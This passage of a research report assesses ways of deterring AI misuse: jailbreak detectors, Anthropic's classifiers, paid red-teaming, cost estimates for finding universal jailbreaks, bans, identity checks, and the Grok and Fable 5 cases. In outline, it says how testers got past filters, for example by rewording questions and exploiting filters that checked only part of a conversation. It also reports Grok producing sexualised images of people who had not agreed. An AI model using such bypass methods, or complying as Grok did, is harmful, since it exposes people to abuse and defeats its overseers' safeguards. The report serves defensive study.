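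1. People label a month of prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers use these to train a detector, a small language model that scores how likely a prompt is to be a jailbreak.
2. During the following week, the detector scores each new prompt and classes it as a jailbreak if the score is above a set threshold.
3. The researchers add that week's prompts to the training data, with the detector's own verdicts as the labels, whether or not those verdicts are right.
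4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far, use the new version for the next week, and repeat.

Retraining a detector on the prompts it scores as likely jailbreaks can work if attacks change gradually. If half of a new prompt's text comes from an old jailbreak, the detector still gives it a high score, so it is added to the training data as a jailbreak. The detector then learns the new half too, which gives it a better chance of catching a later prompt that reuses only that half.

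The test data covered February to December 2023 and contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from JailbreakChat, using the site's votes to estimate which prompts people were using. Most of the rest came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which the researchers had relabelled by hand. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot.

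A detector trained only on the first month of data caught 95.8 percent of later jailbreaks when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. Weekly retraining raised the detection rate to 99.7 percent, the same as when people labelled every prompt. Retraining would therefore reduce the number of missed jailbreaks from 42 to 3 in every 1,000.

The method depends on a good start and frequent updates. In another test, people labelled only the first week, and the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. The method caught 97.3 percent of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6 percent with monthly retraining, and 95.5 percent with no retraining.

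These detection rates are probably too high for a real forum. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 different prompts, so the same texts recurred with new questions attached. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, whereas forum members find out within seconds that a prompt has failed and can then change it. It measures the share of attempts caught, not how many days each new method went uncaught. A detector that misses 0.3 percent of all attempts could still miss one method every time, and forum members would then share that method.

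The retrained detector was also poor at recognising new kinds of attack. It caught only 10 percent of the successful attacks from one automated technique missing from its training data, and 14 percent from another. For these, the researchers tried a second approach that ignores wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, software replaces the harmful question with ten others and counts the kinds of harmful answer that come back. If there are at least five, it classes the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

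This test caught 51 and 79 percent of the same attacks. It is too slow to run on every request and had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so it would be more useful for alerting staff than for blocking users. But it is well suited to shared methods, because people want to share a method that works with any question, which is what the test checks for.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A provider can also train a filter before anyone has attacked it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Staff first wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example questions and answers of each kind, and software produced more by translating them,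 rephrasing them and adding known types of jailbreak.

An input filter and an output filter learn from these examples. As the model writes, the output filter repeatedly estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model mid-sentence. If a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of their 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions. In many of the best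 reports, participants scored well by rewording the question until it looked innocent, or by getting very long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with attacks that were not in the filters' training data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the filters to under 5 percent with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

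Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the low refusal rate comes from the practical version, which was tested against a fixed set of attacks on a single topic. The 86 percent figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed on a model without refusal training.

A 5 percent success rate on the 5,681 unfamiliar attacks would still mean about 280 successes, and forum members need only one good method to copy. How much this matters depends on what the user wants. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions, and making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has only a 0.6 percent chance (0.6^10) of getting ten in a row. Someone who wants one fake nude picture needs to succeed only once, so the same filter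 would give the person in the picture much less protection.

### Later versions

Testers later found universal jailbreaks for this kind of system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found four against Anthropic's updated version, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The main weakness was that each filter checked only part of the conversation, so an answer could seem harmless when checked without the question.

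Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together. This was more secure but took 50 percent more computation to run, so in the next version a small filter checked everything and a larger one checked only what looked suspicious. In the version that Anthropic considers ready for production, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the model already produces as it writes. A high total suggests harmful content. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate filter, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the filter's.

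In the table, a serious weakness is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The amount of computing is relative to the first row.

| Version | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
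| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version and found no universal jailbreak. They found none for the third version either, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in security, because testers found so few weaknesses. If the last version were as weak as the third, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48 percent of the time. Even if it were as weak as the first version, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. These figures treat every attempt as independent, which favors the case for a security gain, since one tester may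 make thousands of similar attempts.

Bypassing a filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one type of bypass and to 32.3 percent with another. In the model of offender choice, this reduces the benefit of an attempt even when it succeeds. A beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong would lose the most.

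### What the first bypass costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

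This comparison involves two different tasks. Finding and applying a method that was already public took 10 minutes, while inventing a new one took 7 hours. The first model's provider might have gained a good deal just by blocking methods that were already public.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then, though protection varied widely. Some recent models could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company had put into its safeguards.

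In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, the cost of running it may be a better measure of how hard they are to find than the hours an expert spends.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, estimated this cost for four models in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from papers, code repositories and online communities, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

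They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

When experts chose 500 combinations, 77 percent were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6 and 2 percent for random search. Experienced forum members also know which ideas tend to work, so the dollar figures may overstate how hard the search would be for them.

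Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote public methods because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. The underlying ideas still worked on the two weaker models. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a Google search. A provider that blocks only exact prompts may therefore make a community rewrite its prompts without having to find a new idea.

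The tests don't show that the two stronger models are secure, because they left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, including AISI's automated technique. 0DIN had also found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5. FAR.AI looked only for universal jailbreaks in the fields that developers guard most closely, so both results could be right if 0DIN's methods worked mainly on less closely guarded subjects or on fewer requests.

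### Harmless requests that get blocked

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At the rates *JailbreaksOverTime* reports for weekly retraining, the filter would block 997 jailbreaks and 999 harmless requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be harmless.

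Anthropic's production system would have refused one request in 2,000 (0.05 percent) in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026. That figure includes any real attacks it caught, so the rate for harmless requests must be lower, and most users would rarely notice the refusals.

Some users are refused more often than the average, however. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would meet far more of them than someone planning a holiday. The refusal rate also depends on how much the filter covers. When Anthropic applied its improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic.

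Keeping false alarms this low would probably be harder for fraud, because many more people have an innocent reason to ask for a polite letter about a bank account than to ask how to purify a restricted chemical. AISI similarly suggests that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to block. The low refusal rates for weapons are therefore weak evidence of how often a scam filter would block ordinary users' harmless requests.

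False refusals also give people with harmless requests a reason to visit a jailbreak-sharing community, and a noticeable new restriction may provoke some explorers. If enough people went looking for bypasses, a stricter filter could bring a forum more readers even as it reduced the number of working methods there. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

### Whether paid testers predict what a forum will do

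Paid testers had some advantages over forum members. Sharma and colleagues told the testers how the safeguards worked and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, so they could try again. Forum members usually have to guess both, and most people who post jailbreaks don't persist for long.

But a reward for finding a jailbreak gives testers little reason to share a promising idea before they have been paid for it. Forum members build on one another's failures, so they might achieve more in 1,000 hours than separate testers would in the same time. Testers could also stop once they got an answer with half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, while explorers who enjoy the search might continue for much longer than the money would justify.

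A large community can also spend far more hours than paid testers looking for bypasses. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. If each had spent eight minutes on Anthropic's latest filters, they would have exceeded the 1,736 hours of paid testing. Most members would never do this, and a beginner's eight minutes are less useful than an expert's, but a test of that length can't rule out that a determined forum might find a bypass within a year.

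The paid tests are therefore better at comparing safeguards than at predicting how long one will last. A filter that takes experts 30 hours to beat is probably harder for forum members to beat than one that takes 10 minutes, but nobody can predict from those 30 hours how many days will pass before a working method appears online.

The best evidence from real communities still comes from the cybercrime forums, where working jailbreaks became scarce and short-lived, as one would expect if providers' safeguards were making bypasses harder to find and quicker to expire. But several safeguards were changing at once, and the forum posts can't show which of them were responsible or how many people gave up. To find out, a provider would have to introduce one filter at a time and count the accounts still using a known method each day afterwards.

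## Identity checks, account bans and limits on access

A provider that can count the accounts using a known bypass can also act against the people who own them. Filters make a bypass harder to use, while monitoring, bans and identity checks make it riskier, because the user may lose an account or be questioned by the police.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides the team's work into five steps. Staff notice suspicious activity through automated tools or outside tips, investigate what the user was doing, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts, and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards.

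Investigators look across conversations because a single request often reveals little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts under invented identities, some of them meant to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The group also asked for code to automate logins, help with lists of usernames, and edits to its internal work reports, which discussed how to keep the operation secure. Most of these requests would look harmless separately, since many office workers ask for help with lists and reports.

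Other companies and public posts can supply the missing evidence. OpenAI investigated a group of scammers in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). It also linked accounts it had banned for developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups, because it had seen the account holders post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups (*Cyber Operation*, 2025). Investigators can also see the results that community members post for credit.

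Waiting for a pattern before banning an account also reduces wrongful bans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000 conversations, and that a million innocent users each have 100 conversations a year. About 95,000 of them would lose their accounts if one flag led to a ban, compared with about 150 if it took three. Someone who sets off the monitor in one of every ten conversations would still almost certainly be banned under the three-flag rule.

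The monitor's mistakes often won't be random, so waiting for three flags before banning an account may not protect honest users. A person who tests companies' computers for weaknesses asks about attacks every working day, and the monitor may wrongly flag them each time for the same reason. Wrongful bans are therefore likely to fall on people whose honest work resembles misuse, including researchers who study jailbreaks. Waiting for three flags also doesn't stop someone who wants one fake picture and gets it at the first attempt.

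A provider has to keep conversations, and sometimes let employees read them, to find patterns. OpenAI could read the influence operation's work reports because the operators had put them into ChatGPT, and ordinary companies also put their work reports into it. A provider could let staff read only flagged conversations and delete the rest after a fixed time, but it would then miss patterns that develop slowly.

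Banned users also need a way to appeal. Appeals would be fairer if the provider explained exactly what the user had done wrong, but Molas and Lopes found banned far-right users sharing what had given them away. Detailed explanations would help some banned users avoid detection next time.

### What counts of banned accounts show

Providers regularly publish how many accounts or groups they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks stopped since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. These figures show that providers catch some misuse, but they don't measure whether stopping these accounts reduces misuse overall.

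A provider bans more accounts if misuse increases, if it gets better at spotting misuse, or if the people it bans keep coming back. Suppose 100 people each lose an account every month and open another the same day. The provider can report 1,200 bans at the end of the year, and all 100 people are still using its model.

Some offenders come back. OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that make video.

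The cases that providers choose to describe are unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found.

Only one of the cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That case concerned distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The stronger safeguards on these models may have kept criminals away, but Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months, and the investigators may have missed some cases.

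A better test of bans would compare people who narrowly reached the threshold for a ban with people who narrowly missed it, and measure how much each group misused the model over the following months. The provider would have to recognise banned users who returned under other names, which is difficult without an identity check. No provider appears to have published such a comparison.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

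Research on ordinary crime suggests that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If the same is true of account bans, providers should prefer frequent short bans to rare long ones. Someone who doesn't expect to get caught has little reason to think about the punishment. A 60 percent chance of a one-month ban should therefore deter more people than a 5 percent chance of a twelve-month ban, although the two are equal in the simple model of choice. The shorter ban would also do less damage to anyone banned by mistake.

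People respond to the risk they perceive, and forum members learn about that risk from one another. If 200 members use a method and 5 percent lose their accounts, ten may complain, while 190 can report that nothing happened. If 60 percent lose their accounts, 120 have reason to complain, and a newcomer would very likely notice.

Certain detection deters few people, however, if the sanction is trivial. In the earlier example, a copier who needs ten hours to replace an account gives up once the chance of detection passes about 23 percent. If replacing it takes only ten minutes, even certain detection brings the total time spent to just a quarter of an hour, far less than the expected benefit of 2.4 hours. Frequent bans and obstacles to opening a new account therefore work best together.

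Nobody seems to have measured how users respond when a provider detects more of them, so it is unknown how far the finding applies to AI misuse. Dupont and colleagues found warnings about AI companies on cybercrime forums. These warnings show that some offenders think about detection, but not how many stopped.

### Identity checks and graded access

An identity check can make a banned account harder to replace. The provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card, or an official document and a matching photograph. Each check limits how many accounts one person can easily open, and the stricter ones also let the provider identify the person.

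Identity checks also shut out some honest users, because not everyone has a bank card or a passport. Others may have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking for advice about a violent husband or a dissident under state surveillance. The checks also leave the provider holding identity documents that criminals would like to steal.

A provider can reduce these drawbacks by vetting only the people who want its more dangerous features. Under this graded access, anyone can use the ordinary service, and vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model in this way. It gave the public Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

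Graded access suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. A bank and a thief who are both looking for flaws in the bank's software may send almost identical requests. A provider can't tell them apart by filtering the requests alone, but it has a better chance if it knows who is asking.

A programme with a few trusted partners leaves out most defenders. Small companies, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software may struggle to join, although criminals attack their software too. Access can also depend on nationality. When the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 after a suspension that June, a set of US organisations regained it first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its other partners, including those abroad.

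An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. People who have passed a check can sell their accounts, and thieves can steal them. A vetted account is especially valuable to a thief because it has fewer safeguards. Criminals can also invent a person to pass the check. Anthropic (2025) included AI-powered "synthetic identity services" among the cases in its August 2025 report on misuse. Trim advertised black-market access to Claude for $4, which suggests that the checks in place in early 2026 added little to a determined user's costs.

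In theory, then, an identity check should do more to deter casual users than professional criminals. None of this evidence measures either effect.

### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen API keys to access customers' accounts. An API key is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Developers sometimes publish their keys by accident along with their code. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to make illicit content, and found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

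Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the cybercrime network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote tools for bypassing the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users then made prohibited images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

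A ban would have been a poor response because each stolen key belonged to an innocent customer. Cancelling a key would have interrupted that customer's software while the thieves moved on to another key. The people who bought access had no accounts of their own to lose.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website that the group depended on. After the court unsealed the documents in January, members discussed who the defendants might be and what could happen to them. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. One sender claimed that a service running on stolen keys had more than 3,500 users.

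In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries. Its amended complaint alleges, among other things, that one of them controlled stolen keys, as well as a website and code used in the scheme. These are claims in a civil case, not findings by a court.

Microsoft says the group's reaction showed a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages suggest that some members suddenly feared being identified, and a group whose members inform on each other will probably find it harder to do business. But members also published a lawyer's personal details, which doesn't suggest much fear. Microsoft also chose which messages to show, and it gives no figures for images, customers or stolen keys before and after the lawsuit.

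Fear might also not have caused any fall in misuse. Seizing the website would have disrupted sales even if every member had been willing to continue. Microsoft named the defendants about seven months after it discovered the misuse, which is a long delay for people who mainly respond to immediate consequences.

Providers can also make stolen keys less useful without having to identify the thief. They can search public code for leaked keys and replace them, or accept a key only when the request comes from its owner's network.

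### X's limits on Grok

X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 are the best documented of these cases, because Grok posted its pictures in public and outsiders could count them. Users replied to someone's photograph and asked Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account posted the result. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by a European research group, found that simple requests were enough to produce such pictures. The case is therefore better evidence about limiting access to a poorly protected feature than about stopping jailbreaks.

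Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, helped start the craze on 31 December by posting a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the number of images rose from 311,762 in the nine days before his post to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on.

Estimates of how many of the images were sexual depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million, including men and children and anyone in swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, which implies more than 23,000 in total. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve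 Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 a day. That is not far from the daily average of 200,000 that Conger and colleagues' figure implies.

X first responded on 8 or 9 January by letting only paying subscribers make images through Grok's public account. On 14 January it announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

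| Period | Restriction on Grok's public account | Images posted | Share showing people in minimal clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | None | 311,762 | About half (sample from 25 December to 1 January) |
| 31 December–8 January | None until the end of the period | Over 4.4 million | No figure for the whole period |
| 9–14 January | Paying subscribers only | Fewer, but no figure published | Under 10 percent on 13–14 January |
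| From 14–15 January | No edits of real people into revealing clothing | No figure published | No figure published |

The first step was partly an identity check. DW reports that xAI meant it to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, argues that people who pay are easier to trace and find it harder to return after a ban, although X accepts cryptocurrency. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the capability instead of removing it.

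Conger and colleagues say that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. In figures from AI Forensics, verified users, most of whom pay, made 22 percent of the images before the change and practically all of them afterwards. As a rough estimate, the total fell by 78 percent if these users kept making images at the same rate and nobody subscribed to use Grok.

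It is less obvious why a paywall would reduce the share of images showing people in minimal clothing. Subscribers may have become more careful once only traceable users could make images, or X may have started filtering requests before it announced the second step. AI Forensics thinks X had probably added safeguards. If the total number of images fell by 78 percent, the number showing people in minimal clothing fell by about 96 percent.

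However, X left open other ways to reach the tool. After the first step, anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X, Gold reported for CNN in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*. The separate Grok website didn't require a login, according to CIR. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children. After the second step, The Verge found that users with free accounts in Britain could still use the tool to undress real women in pictures, according to TechSpot.

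Reuters tested the chatbot itself after the second step. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82 to 67 percent could easily be chance in a sample this small. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

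The restrictions probably reduced sexualised images on Grok's public account, but they may have reduced the total much less. Outsiders can count public posts but can't measure the total, because only xAI knows how many images its app and website produced in private.

Other events could explain part of the public decline. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 12 January, and several governments had opened investigations. Users may also have been losing interest in a craze that had begun less than two weeks earlier. Without a comparable service that made no such changes, nobody can separate these effects from those of X's two steps.

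Musk may have encouraged some people to try to get around the restrictions. On 14 January he posted, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation? Reply below." The post could attract useful reports of weaknesses, but it also gave explorers a challenge with a very large audience. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind fake sexual images, cites a 404 Media article from the same month about a Telegram channel that was jailbreaking Grok "over and over again".

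The restrictions seem to have had some lasting effect. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced images that undressed real people, though users were still getting other explicit material out of Grok (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). Members of Reddit and deepfake forums complained about the stricter moderation.

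The limits also affected honest customers. According to CTech, Reddit users reported that free image-making had practically ended and that paying subscribers' quotas had fallen by as much as 80 percent. A quota limits how many images an account can make, whether they are abusive or harmless, such as cartoons for a birthday card.

European regulators have since gone beyond voluntary limits. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

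### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

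Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the bypass to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about what all the leading models, including those from other companies, could do in cyberattacks. Neither Anthropic nor Axios connects the method in Amazon's report with a jailbreak-sharing community.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Stan reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

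The order prohibited access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they logged in, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It could have kept serving Americans if it had already had an identity check that asked users to prove their citizenship.

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's method worked but disputed that it was dangerous. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It described the requests as routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced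 AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed that the researchers had asked what an ordinary defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things, since a company can be too slow to deal with a bypass that turns out to be minor.

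If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal prevented very little of the behaviour in Amazon's report, because Claude Opus 4.8 could do the same things and remained available throughout. The withdrawal would have prevented more if Fable 5 had a serious weakness that nobody had reported, but there is no public evidence of one. The withdrawal also stopped honest people from using the model for more than two weeks, including those looking for flaws to fix.

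The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

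Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Sharing a jailbreak makes it easier to find, so the same jailbreak would score higher if it were posted on a popular forum than if it were reported privately.

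With a scale like this, a government might respond to a minor bypass with something less drastic than a shutdown. The scale would not protect the person who reports the bypass. Amazon could call the Treasury Secretary, but an independent researcher who finds a similar weakness may worry about losing an account, because the testing itself can look like misuse. A provider can remove much of that worry by promising not to ban people who stay within published limits and report their findings privately. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel where security researchers could submit possible bypasses of its cyber safeguards.

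## Warning messages and official rewards for reporting bypasses

A private channel like the one Anthropic opened gives people who find bypasses an alternative to posting them on a forum, and a payment for reporting a bypass could compete with the praise for posting it. A provider can also try to influence people earlier, through the wording of the model's refusals. A refusal could remove an excuse by pointing out the harm, or avoid provoking someone whose request was innocent. Almost all the evidence on such messages comes from warnings about other offences.

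### Warnings to intruders

Early experiments with online warnings mostly used honeypots, which are decoy computers that let intruders in and record what they do. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up honeypots on an American university's network. Some showed intruders a warning that the system was under surveillance, and the rest showed no warning. The researchers recorded 971 intrusions on 86 computers in the spring of 2011, and 3,768 on another 502 the following autumn and winter.

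The warning seemed to shorten intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. At any given moment, a visit was 29 percent more likely to end if the computer had displayed the warning. On repeat visits, this shortening effect was weaker for computers with fast connections, which are more useful to an attacker.

Researchers at Cambridge later repeated the experiment for a year on the same university's network. They added a third group of honeypots, which displayed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning. Across 3,795 intrusions, neither text had a statistically significant effect on how long intruders stayed, probably because hardly any of the intruders were human. In 95 percent of the sessions nobody typed anything, and the other 176 sessions came from only 25 internet addresses. In a separate test, the researchers asked anyone who had guessed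 a password to type a single digit, and only 99 of 78,493 logins passed. The shorter visits in the original experiment may therefore have come from simple programs that couldn't handle an unexpected block of text.

This removes much of the case for such banners, because NSCR had counted shorter intrusions as their clearest benefit in its 2021 review. Other honeypot experiments had mixed results. In one summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed who could open them. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, a randomised trial, tested whether a surveillance notice led intruders to type fewer commands. According to *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022), it did so only in the longest intrusions.

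Some of an AI model's refusals go to programs, such as the agents that Pliny described using against Fable 5. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested what agents do when a search tool refuses to return anything. When two of the agents had no evidence for an answer, they declined to give one an average of 79.5 percent of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7 percent after an explanation and 92.5 percent after a direct instruction. The messages had much less effect on two stronger models. None of these agents was trying to get past the refusal, so an attacker's agent would probably be harder to influence.

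### Warnings to people looking for sexual images

To test warnings on people, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, built a fitness website in Australia and removed records of bots from the results. The website carried an advert for a fake pornography site called Just Barely Legal, a lawful stand-in for a site with sexual images of children. The researchers randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked on the advert to five groups. One group went straight to the fake site's entrance page. Each of the others first saw one of four full-screen warnings:

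- the material might lead viewers to become sexually aroused by children
- the people in it might suffer long-term distress
- police might use IP addresses to track users
- viewing it might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest

CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime prevention programmes, reports that 73 percent of the 100 people who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 48 percent of the 99 who saw the warning about arrest. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 38 percentage points. (NSCR's review says that the warning halved visits, but these figures show a fall of about a third.)

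People who saw a warning also had to click through an extra screen, and that interruption alone may have deterred some of them. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller, statistically unreliable effects for the two warnings about harm, which interrupted people in the same way. This suggests that the mention of arrest mattered, but the other three warned groups averaged only 73 people each, too few to rank the messages with much confidence.

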